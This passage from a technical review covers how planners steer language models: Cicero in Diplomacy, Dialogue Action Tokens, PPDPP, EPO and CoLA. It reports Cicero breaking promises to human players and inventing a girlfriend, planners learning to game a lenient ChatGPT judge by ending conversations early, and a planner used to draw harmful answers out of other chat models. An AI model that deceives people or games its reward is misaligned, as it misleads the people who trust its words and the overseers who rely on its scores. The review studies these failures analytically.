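| Diplodocus, weaker anchor | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, too large to rank the top three agents, but DORA is clearly behind. Three experts reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and all chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to work with.

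An agent that started from a human imitation policy but then trained without an anchor became steadily worse at predicting human moves, while Diplodocus with the stronger anchor kept predicting them well as its scores rose. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) uses a fixed anchor for the same reason in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Developers of reasoning models often replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy instead. This can work when only the right answer counts, but an agent that needs human allies can't let its conventions drift away from theirs as it trains.

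Cicero's self-play also used a fixed anchor, a model of all seven players' moves together. Self-play left out messages because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. If two human allies tend to attack the same country at once, the model reflects that coordination without access to their messages.

### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. Its 82 human opponents did not know they were playing an AI. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the available score, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

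Cicero scored more than double the human average, but the scores in each game add up to 100%, so any points Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. Its score was about 1.8 times an equal share of 14.3%.

### What the filters removed

Cicero's language model was never trained with reward, but it still made many mistakes, such as contradicting itself, discussing impossible moves and miscounting armies. To train filters that catch nonsense, the researchers corrupted real messages, for instance by changing a place name or having a weaker model fill in missing words.

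| Filter | What it removes | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nonsense classifiers | Contradictions, wrong names, irrelevant replies | 53% of messages in live games |
| Intent check | Messages that make Cicero's planned move look less likely | 19% of messages in live games |
| Simple rules | Repetitive, very short or offensive messages, and off-board chat | 15% of a sample from live games |
| Value check | Messages likely to cost Cicero points | Worst three of eight candidates, in about 15% of cases by design |

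The nonsense filters were deliberately strict. Annotators had marked 24% of the 1,448 messages used to tune them as nonsense. The filters caught 90% of these but flagged 63% of all the messages, so about two thirds of what they rejected was sensible. Roughly 6% of the messages that passed were nonsense. Rejecting a good message does little harm when the model can write another, while one absurd message can lose an ally. Bad messages also tend to lead to more bad messages, because the model imitates its own earlier style. One rule therefore stopped the model from sending two messages in a row that were each under 20 characters.

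The value check makes the choice of words depend on reward again. For each candidate message, the planner estimates how the recipient would react and how that would affect Cicero's score. This is a mild form of best-of-n, and it mainly stops Cicero from revealing an attack to the player it is targeting.

### Did the messages help Cicero win?

The league result doesn't show how much the language contributed, because a strong enough planner might have won even with poor messages. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. The people knew they faced an AI but not which players it controlled.

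Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if every seat had an equal chance. For all seven countries, copies of Cicero also ended with more supply centres on average than people playing the same country.

To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before negotiation and checked whether the player later switched to a move that someone had suggested. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for Cicero's suggestions to people. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make".

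Some of the gap may come from distrust. Players soon became fairly good at spotting Cicero, and they suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They also reported lying in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. The same suggestion might have worked better from a player they believed to be human.

In another 180 games, all seven players were copies of Cicero, and only three could send messages. Copies that sent normal messages did almost no better than copies that sent random messages from old games. The best version gained 0.2 supply centres, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

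Meta's simulations support this. Brown and colleagues found that sending more messages made a negligible difference when Cicero played against copies of itself, but a large difference against six agents that imitated people. Against the imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% normally, 13.7% when silent and 50.4% when it sent about four times as many messages. But removing the intents, along with all the filters, raised the score from 32.0% to 35.5%. The imitation agents had learned that people who write often are usually friendly, so they responded to the number of messages rather than their quality.

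The league games provide better evidence. The researchers counted how often Cicero and another player matched a support order to a move. This happened 2.6 times per game with the orders Cicero gave, and would have happened 2.1 times with the orders it had planned before each conversation. The figure for human players was 3.5. Conversation therefore improved coordination, though Cicero still coordinated less than people did. Neither team tested a silent Cicero against people, so it is unknown how many points this earned.

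### Broken promises

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful" to the players it was talking to. The planner gives the language model the moves Cicero intends to make, so a message should be true when Cicero sends it, but it becomes false if a later message changes the plan. Andrew Goff, a member of the team, wrote in a question-and-answer thread posted by MetaAI_Official that Cicero only "lied" by accident.

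*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, rejects this account. It cites games in which Cicero broke agreements and one in which, according to the survey, Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another game, Cicero explained an absence by inventing a girlfriend. The forum post *we need to talk about cicero* calls the designers' view the "strategic flexibility" reading and contrasts it with the survey's.

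The design explains how both sides could find support. Cicero can abandon a promise very cheaply. When it chooses its orders, it maximises

value + λ ln τ(orders)

If the anchor expects a player to keep a promise 95% of the time, keeping it is worth an extra 0.003 × ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 0.009 at the usual λ of 0.003. Cicero will therefore break the promise if that gains it one percentage point (0.01) of the final score. It also ignores the damage to the relationship, because it considers only how messages relate to the current turn's moves.

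The link between words and plans is also weaker for later turns. The planner chooses only the current turn's moves, and a model of human play supplies the later moves in the intent. When Cicero proposes a long alliance, it is saying what a person might say, without a plan of its own behind the proposal. The other player has no more reason to rely on this promise than on a deliberately deceptive one, even though it isn't meant to deceive.

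Other false statements were errors. About 7% of unfiltered messages in the expert ratings didn't match the plan, and in a separate test the intent check caught only 65% of such mismatches. The mention of a girlfriend was probably also an error, since the training messages contain a lot of talk about players' lives.

Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Cicero broke commitments to people in 0.76% of its messages, while people broke commitments to one another in 1.5% of theirs. Only about half of the broken commitments their program flagged were real, and it missed broken alliances that didn't involve a specific move. Still, the figures suggest that Cicero was no more treacherous than its human opponents, even though they suspected it twice as often as they suspected one another.

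### Newer agents

More recent work has changed Cicero's planner or its message writer, or merged the two. *DipLLM* (2025) uses a fine-tuned language model as the planner. It beats Cicero in games without messages using 1.5% of the data Cicero used, so a planner no longer needs a specialised network, though those games don't test the message writer.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game without a separate planner. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that this arrangement can hurt strong planners. With negotiation turned on, OpenAI's o1 model ended with far fewer supply centres, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. Every model tested nearly always sent messages that matched its stated aims, so incoherent talk doesn't explain o1's losses. Both models are now old, and the test didn't include a version of o1 with a separate writer.

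*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models in which reward training changes the message-writing network. Its automated analysis suggests that alliance proposals come to contain more cooperative phrases, such as "work together". It also lists messages that mask aggressive intentions among the behaviours to examine. Reward could not teach Cicero's message-writing network to mask intentions, although the value check could still choose the message that revealed the least.

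## A small planner steering a frozen chat model: Dialogue Action Tokens

Cicero's planner could give its language model a readable plan because Diplomacy has a fixed set of legal moves, but most conversations have no such set. In *Dialogue Action Tokens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a planner for conversations in general. Before each reply, it sends a frozen chat model a short code of learned numbers. They write in the abstract that this design "avoids the problem of language degradation under reward optimization". The planner raised the model's scores, but they did not measure the quality of its language, and one of their footnotes suggests that freezing the model isn't enough to keep its language from degrading.

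### From a conversation to 64 numbers

Li and colleagues describe a conversation as a *Markov decision process*, the usual way to set up a game for reinforcement learning. The state is the scenario plus everything the two speakers have said, and an action is one whole message. After the other speaker replies, a judge scores the conversation so far. A conversation with three turns therefore has three decisions, however long the messages are. The latent-action planners of 2019 simplified bargaining in the same way.

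These states and actions are still text, but many standard algorithms need lists of numbers. The frozen model provides the list for the state. When Llama-2-7B, a chat model from Meta, reads a conversation, its last layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. The final token's numbers have to contain what the model needs to predict the next word, so they can serve as a summary of the conversation. The planner, a small neural network, turns this summary into an action of 64 numbers.

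A matrix W then expands the 64 numbers into two lists of 4,096, the size of the lists that represent words at the model's input. The program puts these two *prefix tokens* in front of the conversation, and the frozen model writes its reply as if they were two extra words. In symbols, the model samples its reply q from

f( q | π(g(e)) W, e )

Here e is the conversation, g(e) is the summary, π is the planner and f is the frozen model. The frozen model can use the two prefix tokens when it generates each later word, so they can affect the whole reply. The planner calculates a new pair for each turn.

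Each prefix token is a weighted sum of 64 fixed vectors stored in W, and the planner chooses the weights. The tokens don't stand for any words. Other prefix methods typically learn tens or hundreds of such tokens for a task.

### Copying the model before steering it

An untrained planner would put two random tokens in front of every conversation. Li and colleagues therefore begin with *self-cloning*, which trains the planner and W to leave the model's behaviour as it was. They record conversations by the unsteered model and minimise

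L = −Σ ln f( q | π(g(e)) W, e )

where q is the message that the unsteered model actually wrote and the sum runs over all its turns in all the conversations. The loss is low when the frozen model, with the prefix in place, still assigns a high probability to its own original messages. On average, it equals a constant plus the forward KL divergence from the unsteered model to the steered one, so self-cloning starts the planner close to the reference.

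Afterwards, the steered model scored 3.24 on the main test, the same as the unsteered model. The researchers then froze W, so only the planner learned from reward.

They also found they could skip self-cloning by building W from the directions in which the model's word embeddings vary most and repeating the resulting token to fill the prefix.

### Learning from 10,000 recorded conversations

With W fixed, the planner receives one list of numbers, outputs another and gets a reward, much like a program learning to control a robot arm. Li and colleagues trained it with TD3+BC, an existing algorithm for such problems that learns entirely from recorded data.

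Dialogue Action Tokens recorded 10,000 three-turn conversations, adding random noise to the planner's 64 numbers at every turn. The steered model always chose its most probable next word in these conversations, so that less of the variation in reward came from chance differences in its wording.

TD3+BC trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s:

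Q(s, a) = r + γ × average Q(s′, a′)

The reward for the current turn is r, the next state and action are s′ and a′, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. An opening message that earns little can still have a high value if it leads to a good third turn. The planner learns to maximise the average of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − ‖π(s) − a‖²

where a is now the recorded action and λ sets how much the predicted reward counts. The squared term, called behaviour cloning, penalises the planner for moving its 64 numbers away from those in the recordings.

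For two normal distributions with the same fixed spread, KL divergence is proportional to the squared distance between their centres. The squared term therefore acts much like a KL penalty on the planner's actions. It doesn't determine how much the text changes, because a small change in the prefix may alter the frozen model's output a lot or hardly at all.

Several other choices keep the planner's influence small. It controls only 64 numbers and two tokens, and it can't change the language model's weights. Reward training leaves the self-cloned planner unchanged. It trains a separate network, and the program adds that network's output to the planner's.

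Training on recorded conversations also limits how far the planner can exploit a flaw in the judge. In ordinary reward training, a policy can find a trick, use it more often and earn more reward for it in the next round. Here, the planner trains once on a fixed set of conversations and gets no feedback on its new behaviour. This also limits how much it can discover, but training took under ten minutes on a single GPU, not counting the time spent collecting the conversations.

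However, the equations set no limit on the size of the 64 numbers, so the planner could drift towards producing codes unlike any the frozen model has received, as Zhao and colleagues suspected theirs did. Behaviour cloning makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Scores on Sotopia

The main test used Sotopia, a collection of 450 simulated social situations such as negotiating, persuading and working together. Two language models each play a character with a private goal and usually some secrets. GPT-4 rates each character on seven scales: achieving the goal, being believable, gaining knowledge, keeping secrets, maintaining the relationship, obeying social rules and gaining material benefits. The overall score is the average of the seven and can range from about −3.6 to 6.4. To save money, Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the judge during training.

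The table shows scores with two different partners. The planner trained only with the Llama-2 partner.

| Speaker | With Llama-2-7B | With Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.24 ± 0.14 | 3.25 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B, planner after self-cloning | 3.24 ± 0.15 | 3.29 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-2-7B, planner after reward training | 3.59 ± 0.13 | 3.73 ± 0.14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.25 ± 0.14 | 3.39 ± 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 3.53 ± 0.14 | 3.65 ± 0.12 |

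The paper states that the steered model outperforms GPT-4, but the lead is well within the error. The scores have 68% intervals, which extend roughly one standard error on either side. If the scores are independent, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 0.19. The steered model leads GPT-4 by 0.06 and 0.08 points, both less than half of that standard error.

The improvement over the unsteered model is better supported. It is 0.35 points (1.8 standard errors) with the Llama-2 partner and 0.48 points (2.4 standard errors) with the Llama-3 partner. The second result also shows that the planner still worked with a partner it had not trained with.

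The average rose by 0.35, or about 2.5 points in total across the seven scales, but the paper doesn't show which scales improved. A more agreeable speaker could earn a higher average without achieving more of its goal. *SDPO (2025)*, which trains agents for the same environment, focuses on the goal and relationship scales because an OpenAI model's ratings closely match people's on those two.

In a second experiment, the same kind of planner made a chat model better at getting harmful answers from other chat models, so the method can be used for harmful goals as well as useful ones.

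### Does freezing the model protect its language?

A frozen model can still write badly when its input is unfamiliar. Li and colleagues mention in a footnote, without giving numbers, that adding more prefix tokens could make the language worse in preliminary studies. The model was frozen in those studies too, so the quality of the text depended on keeping the prefix short as well as on freezing the weights.

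Dialogue Action Tokens also tests other positions for the two tokens. After self-cloning, which aims only to preserve the model's behaviour, and before any reward training, the model scored 3.24 with the tokens at the start, 2.72 with them at the end, and 1.67 with them between the scenario and the conversation. These scores don't measure fluency directly, but they show that putting two learned tokens in the wrong place can nearly halve a frozen model's score.

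The paper reports neither perplexity nor KL divergence. The researchers could have estimated the KL fairly easily by scoring the steered model's replies with and without the prefix, and then compared it with the KL of KL-penalised models. They also didn't fine-tune Llama-2 with a KL penalty for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the planner preserves language better than the usual method at the same reward.

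Some indirect evidence suggests that the text stayed readable. Believability counts towards the score, and gibberish would probably have lowered several of the other ratings. The sample conversations are also fluent.

One of those samples shows why fluency is not enough. Two roommates, Isabelle and Donovan, must divide three books, two hats and a ball, much like the players in the 2017 bargaining game. Each wants as many points as possible.

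| | Each book | Each hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isabelle's true values | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Donovan's true values | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Values the steered Donovan first gives | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Values they finally agree on | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The unsteered Donovan is dismissive. He offers Isabelle the books and hats, keeps the ball for himself, and then complains that the items are "just stuff". The steered Donovan is more polite, but he first gets two of his own values wrong. After Isabelle brings up sentimental value, he suggests new numbers, which happen to be his true values. She accepts these numbers for both of them, and he says, "Great, let's write it down."

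Donovan and Isabelle never decide who gets what. Giving each item to the person who values it more would have earned Donovan 9 points for the books and Isabelle 11 for the hats and ball. The conversation is more cooperative, but neither speaker earns any points. Li and colleagues still present it as an improvement in which both speakers come closer to their goals. We can't tell from one conversation how often this happened, but the researchers chose this one to illustrate the planner's success.

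### Planners that choose a named strategy

A planner can avoid unfamiliar inputs by giving the frozen model an instruction in English. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner called PPDPP that does this. A small language model, RoBERTa, reads the conversation and picks one strategy from a list written by experts. The program looks up the matching instruction and adds it to the prompt for ChatGPT, which writes the message.

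The planner first learns from human conversations labelled with strategies. It then trains in conversations between two copies of ChatGPT, while a third copy judges the outcome. The judge answers the same multiple-choice question ten times, and the program converts the answers to numbers and averages them. The program subtracts 0.1 points for each turn before the end, to discourage the planner from prolonging conversations.

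This arrangement limits how far reward training can move the text. Suppose the planner starts by choosing each of 11 bargaining strategies equally often. However much training changes its choices, the distribution of ChatGPT's next message can move at most ln 11, or 2.4 nats, from the starting one, because ChatGPT still responds to each instruction in the same way. Prefix tokens have no comparable limit, because they can take values the planner has never used before.

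But a short list limits what the planner can control. The bargaining strategies don't specify a price, for instance, so ChatGPT still decides how much to offer. Deng and colleagues found that, with the planner, two other language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, got better prices than ChatGPT but reached fewer deals. They suggest that ChatGPT is more inclined to compromise.

They also asked people to compare PPDPP's bargaining messages with those of three methods that prompt ChatGPT without a trained planner. Depending on the method, people found PPDPP's messages more natural in 9% to 25% of comparisons and less natural in 3% to 7%. The rest were ties, as one would expect when the same model writes every message. The test didn't compare messages before and after reward training, but it gives more direct evidence about language than the experiments with prefix tokens do.

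### Better prices, more deals or a lenient judge

*Planning Like Human* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) added search to this design. In its system, the Dual-Process Dialogue Planner (DPDP), a small network usually picks the strategy. When the network's two most probable strategies are nearly tied, DPDP simulates several possible continuations before choosing. Such a decision can need up to 30 calls to ChatGPT, compared with three for the small network alone.

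*DialogXpert* (Rakib, Mehrish and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with a method that needs less computation, about four calls per turn. A frozen language model proposes four suitable strategies from the list, and a small network trained on reward picks one. The system also tracks the other speaker's emotions.

All three teams tested their planners as buyers in simulated price negotiations. In the table, a price score of 0 means the buyer paid the seller's target price, and 1 means it paid its own target price. Failed negotiations also score 0, so dividing the average score by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal gives the average for completed deals.

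| Buyer | Deals reached | Price score, all negotiations | Price score, completed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT without a planner | 38% | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| PPDPP, before reward training | 66% | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| PPDPP, after | 61% | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| DPDP, small network only | 74% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| DPDP, search at every turn | 97% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| DialogXpert, before reward training | 88% | 0.30 | 0.34 |
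| DialogXpert, after | 97% | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Reward training made PPDPP a tougher buyer. It got much better prices in the deals it reached, but it reached slightly fewer of them. The 2017 agents changed in the same direction, but they lost so many deals with people that their overall score fell. PPDPP's overall score rose, but its sellers were copies of ChatGPT, so it may not have faced sellers who walk away from a stubborn buyer, as some people do.

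DPDP's small network got about the same price per deal as PPDPP, so its higher overall score came from closing more deals. Searching at every turn closed nearly every deal, but at worse prices. He et al. suggest that search tends to produce compromises because it ends a conversation as soon as the benefit passes a set threshold.

The DialogXpert rows in the table are not directly comparable with the others, because DialogXpert used Qwen2.5-14B to write the buyer's lines, play the seller and act as the judge. Rakib and colleagues list PPDPP's results under Vicuna, but Deng and colleagues obtained them with ChatGPT. With Vicuna, DialogXpert reached a deal 94% of the time and scored 0.38 overall.

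These planners also made conversations much shorter, which is a warning sign. In a test of emotional support, PPDPP succeeded in 85% of conversations, while DPDP with constant search and DialogXpert both succeeded in 99%, taking only 2.1 and 2.3 turns on average. He and colleagues call such short conversations clearly unrealistic, since two turns are unlikely to resolve someone's problem. They found that the ChatGPT judge sometimes misread the person's state and ended the conversation too early. The same judge supplied the rewards in training, so the planners could learn to earn rewards with fluent messages that didn't help anyone.

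The difference is much smaller in human ratings. On 20 emotional-support conversations, with Vicuna generating the text for both systems, annotators preferred DialogXpert overall in 51% of comparisons and PPDPP in 41%.

A learned code can express more than a fixed list of strategies. In a test of persuading someone to donate to charity, Rakib and colleagues report that LDPP, a 2025 planner that uses learned codes, succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 46% for PPDPP. The two systems used different language models, so the codes may not account for the whole gap. DialogXpert, which uses a list of strategies and the same small language model as LDPP, succeeded 88% of the time.

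### A planner that writes its own strategies

In *EPO*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the fixed list but kept the instructions in English. Their planner is a Llama-3-8B model that writes a strategy of up to ten words each turn. A frozen chat model reads the strategy and can ignore it if it seems unhelpful. After each practice conversation, GPT-4o picks out the strategies that mattered most for the speaker's goal, and training makes the planner more likely to write those.

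The trained planner raised frozen GPT-4o's average goal score on Sotopia from 8.16 to 8.84 out of 10, and from 6.27 to 7.78 on a set of harder situations. An untrained Llama-3-8B planner raised the score on the harder set only to 6.50, so most of the gain there came from training. However, GPT-4o also judged the test, so the planner may have learned some of GPT-4o's preferences.

Language drift could still affect the strategies, because reward training changes the weights of the model that writes them and the training objective has no KL penalty. The frozen chat model that reads the strategies probably limits this drift, much as the fixed partner did in 2017, because a strategy it can't understand is unlikely to help it reach the goal.

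A frozen model also keeps its weaknesses. In ALFWorld, a text-based test of household tasks, GPT-4o completed 39% of familiar kinds of task by reasoning on its own and 46% with a planner trained on example strategies. A Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned to write both the strategies and the actions completed 61%. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to GPT-4o's poor performance in that environment, which the planner's strategies only partly overcame.

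### Later tests of the prefix planner

Two later papers retested Dialogue Action Tokens on Sotopia while proposing methods of their own. *EPO* points out that the original planner was trained on Sotopia's own situations and tested on only 50 conversations. With 10,000 training conversations and 450 situations, it would have trained on each situation about 22 times. *EPO*'s test used separate situations for training and all 450 for evaluation.

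The other test is in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a partly overlapping team. It also used separate situations for training and testing. The table shows goal scores out of 10. The rows for the 70-billion-parameter model come from *EPO*. The last column shows scores after the researchers fine-tuned the whole chat model with GRPO and a weak KL penalty.

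| Chat model and partner | No planner | PPDPP | Prefix planner | EPO | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, with itself | 7.48 | 7.63 | 7.76 | 8.53 | – |
| Same, harder situations | 4.98 | 4.86 | 5.11 | 7.48 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with itself | 6.99 | 7.20 | 7.34 | 7.94 | 8.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o | 7.68 | 7.81 | 7.78 | 8.37 | 8.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with itself | 7.91 | 7.97 | 7.97 | 8.09 | 8.87 |
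| Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-4o | 6.71 | 8.07 | 8.11 | 8.41 | 8.52 |

The prefix planner improved results in every row, but usually by less than 0.4 points. Its only large gain was for Qwen with GPT-4o as the partner. PPDPP gained almost as much there, so little of that improvement was specific to prefix tokens. Planners that produced strategies as text did better in every row.

These comparisons may understate how well the older methods perform, since the researchers were testing them against their own. The *EPO* version of PPDPP chose among five broad types of action, such as "speak" and "leave", which hardly count as strategies. The other test gave PPDPP 17 real strategies but trained the prefix planner on 3,000 recorded conversations instead of 10,000.

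The last column is the nearest thing to the comparison missing from the original paper. Fine-tuning with a KL penalty raised the goal score far more than the prefix planner did. However, the fine-tuned models had first been trained on examples written by a much larger model, and this training brought Qwen to 8.22 when it talked to itself. They also reasoned at length before each reply, but that explains only part of the gap, because a version of Qwen trained to answer without reasoning still scored 8.55.

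Even with the KL penalty (β = 0.001), Wang and colleagues found early on that the model's answers grew longer without any better strategy, so they added a reward for short answers. Without that reward, Qwen used 1,705 tokens per turn instead of 905, and its goal score fell from 8.87 to 8.59. Neither retest reports perplexity or KL divergence for the prefix planner, so the claim that the planner protects language remains untested.

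Other recent work supports the narrower claim that a few learned tokens can control a frozen model without doing much harm if they are trained on text instead of reward. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens (2026)* trains a token for each of several behaviours that a program can check. The tokens controlled the model better than written instructions did, and response quality stayed comparable. In *Four Tokens to Find Waldo (2026)*, a short learned prefix guides a frozen image-and-text model through a three-step search. The researchers trained the prefix on worked examples, partly to avoid having to work out which step had earned a reward.

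Keeping the intervention brief also seems to help when it changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of its input. Zhu and Zhu (2026) found in *One Token Can Be Enough* that steering activations over a short span, sometimes a single token, often kept much of the control and damaged general abilities less than steering throughout the reply.

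## Planning inside a model's activations

A planner can also steer a frozen model by changing its activations while it runs. Researchers at Google used this approach to build a planner that holds one aim over many steps, though they tested it on movement, not text. CoLA, a related method for text, gives a language model 64 learned codes and trains a planner to choose one for every token. Both methods beat ordinary reward training in most of their tests. But a strong enough change to the activations makes a model incoherent, so freezing the weights doesn't guarantee fluent writing.

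### A controller halfway through the model

Each layer of a typical language model reads a running list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and adds its own results to it. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, insert a controller near the middle layer, which changes the list like this:

e ← e + U e

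Here e is the list of activations at the current step, and U is a learned matrix. If U is all zeros, the model behaves as it did before.

The base models were small and predicted an agent's next movement instead of the next word. In one environment, the agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid and must visit coloured squares in a set order. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot walks between coloured areas, and each action sets the forces at its eight joints. The training recordings contained what the agents saw and did, but not which colour they were heading for.

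The models learned to track that goal anyway, because it helps predict the next movement. A simple classifier could partly recover the goal from the activations. The researchers used goal labels to train a separate controller U for each goal. When they switched these controllers on by hand in the right order, the models completed longer routes with goals in new orders at a high rate.

### Learning when to change aim

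The next version had no labels. A second network, the *metacontroller*, had to work out from the recordings what the goals were and when they changed. During training, its encoder reads the activations for a whole recording, including later steps, and proposes a code of eight numbers at every step. A gate then sets how much of the proposal to use:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

The value β sets how much of the proposed code z̃ replaces the current code z, from none at β = 0 to all at β = 1. A decoder turns z into the matrix U.

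With the base model frozen, the program trains the metacontroller to minimise

Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | observations and codes so far) + α D( N(μₜ, σₜ²) ‖ N(0, 1) ) ]

The first term is small when the steered model gives a high probability to the recorded action aₜ. The encoder represents each proposal as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the second term, weighted by α, is the KL divergence of that distribution from a standard normal distribution.

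This KL term penalises the encoder for the information it sends, rather than comparing the steered model with a reference model. For a single number, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), so a precise proposal with a mean of 2 and a σ of 0.1 adds 3.8 nats. A standard normal proposal adds nothing, but it carries no information. Sending the precise proposal once and then closing the gate for 29 steps adds 3.8 nats in total, while sending it at all 30 steps adds 114. The useful strategy with the lowest penalty is therefore to send one code each time the aim changes.

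The metacontroller learned to do this. Its gate stayed close to 0 or 1, and in the sample recordings it opened when the agent changed goals. The KL term also keeps the codes in a range the decoder was trained on. The unstable continuous codes in the bargaining experiments lacked this constraint during reward training.

The codes only partly transferred to new situations. Inserting a code for "go to blue" at step 30 of a new robot run raised the success rate from 23% to 36%. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, inserting the second colour's code raised success from 10% to 24%.

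### Reward training in the code space

A planner can't look ahead in a live run, so for reward training the researchers replaced the encoder with a network that reads only the activations so far. They trained this network while keeping the base model, gate and decoder fixed. They also rounded the gate to 0 or 1, so that each code stays in use until the gate opens. They call this *internal RL* because the planner acts inside the model and treats the rest of it as part of the environment.

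The test route on the grid had twelve squares, making up six goals of two squares each. It was twice as long as the training routes, which included none of its steps from one goal to the next. The only reward was one point for finishing the whole route.

The base model finished such routes about once in a million attempts. A planner that chose at random among the four possible goals six times would get the right order once in 4,096 attempts, provided the frozen model reached each goal.

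Internal RL reached a high success rate in both environments, while none of the alternatives learned the task within a million attempts. GRPO, applied to individual movements, almost never received a reward and learned nothing. Another alternative, which had to choose a new code at every step, succeeded fairly often at first but didn't improve, probably because training had to assign credit for one point of reward across up to 100 decisions on the grid or 500 for the robot.

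### Freezing the base model or training it too

Kobayashi and colleagues also trained the base model and the metacontroller together on the same loss. On the grid, both started from random weights. For the robot, the base model started from its pretrained weights.

Joint training still lowered the loss, but the separate aims disappeared. At most values of α, the gate opened once, at the start, and then stayed closed. With a frozen base model, the gate opened at the changes of goal over a wide range of α. During later reward training, the jointly trained system's success rate stayed near zero.

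A likely reason is that a frozen model already represents one goal at a time, so the most useful code is one that sets the next goal. If the base model is also trained, it can learn to work out a whole route from the first code, or to do without codes. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

Joint training here meant imitating recordings, without any reward. Freezing therefore helped by preserving a structure the planner could use, rather than by protecting the model's language from reward updates.

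None of these experiments involved text. The researchers designed both environments around a few distinct goals, but the equivalent goals in a paragraph or a conversation are much less clear. They suggest language-model reasoning as a next step and caution that their results come from a controlled setting.

### A code for every token

*Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a system called CoLA on Llama-3.1-8B. At each token, a planner reads the text so far and samples one of 64 codes. A small *merge module* combines the code with Llama's final activations. The system then writes the most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the choice of code.

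During training, an extra network takes the text and the next token as input and picks the code that best helps the merge module predict that token. The planner doesn't receive the next token, so it learns to predict the code.

| Stage | Parts that change | Training material |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the codes | Code-picking network and merge module | 200 billion tokens of ordinary text |
| Starting the planner | Planner | The codes picked for 100 billion of those tokens |
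| Fine-tuning for a task | Llama's own weights, and in one version the planner | Example answers |
| Reward training | Planner only | Reward |

The language model is frozen only during reward training. For the harder tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned all of Llama's original weights, because the pretrained model didn't follow instructions well enough.

The codes give the planner a lot of control over wording. On held-out text, Llama's average prediction loss was 1.77, and CoLA's was 0.45 when it had the right code, so the code removes about three quarters of the uncertainty about the next token. In the latent-action planners of 2019, by contrast, one code covered a whole message and the decoder chose the words.

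CoLA still limits the damage from optimising for reward. After any text, the planner can reach at most 64 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and each is the language model's top-ranked token under some code. The planner also can't send the merge module a code it wasn't trained on. But the design doesn't prevent a series of poor choices, each of which makes the next token harder to get right.

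### Reward, variety and retained abilities

The table compares CoLA with an ordinary Llama model that had the same fine-tuning data and token-level reward training. MATH-500 tests competition maths. ALFWorld tests household tasks and ScienceWorld tests science tasks, both in text-based environments.

| Test | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, after reward | CoLA, fine-tuned | CoLA, after reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
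| MATH-500 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 41.0 | 42.4 |
| ALFWorld, familiar tasks | 68.6 | 68.6 | 75.7 | 77.9 |
| ALFWorld, new tasks | 67.9 | 71.6 | 70.9 | 74.6 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | 17.0 | 18.0 | 24.7 | 28.4 |
| ScienceWorld, new tasks | 17.5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 21.8 |

After reward training, CoLA scored higher than Llama on every test, by an average of 6.6 points. It was already 5.1 points ahead before that training, so most of its lead came from the codes' effect on fine-tuning. Reward training added an average of 2.5 points to CoLA and 1.0 to Llama.

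Codes drawn at random also produced more varied text than ordinary sampling from Llama. The researchers measured variety by how much several continuations of the same text differed in meaning. Nonsense could score well on this measure, so they also used a model that scores text quality, which gave higher scores to text from random codes than to text from random tokens.

The clearest evidence about language comes from training with no KL penalty. Jia and colleagues trained reward models for academic, business, entertainment and literary styles of answer. GPT-4 then judged which of two models suited each style better.

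| Comparison, averaged over the four styles | Share won by the first model |
|---|---|
| CoLA against Llama, both with a KL penalty | 64.0% |
| CoLA against Llama, neither with a penalty | 96.1% |
| CoLA without a penalty against CoLA with one | 52.7% |
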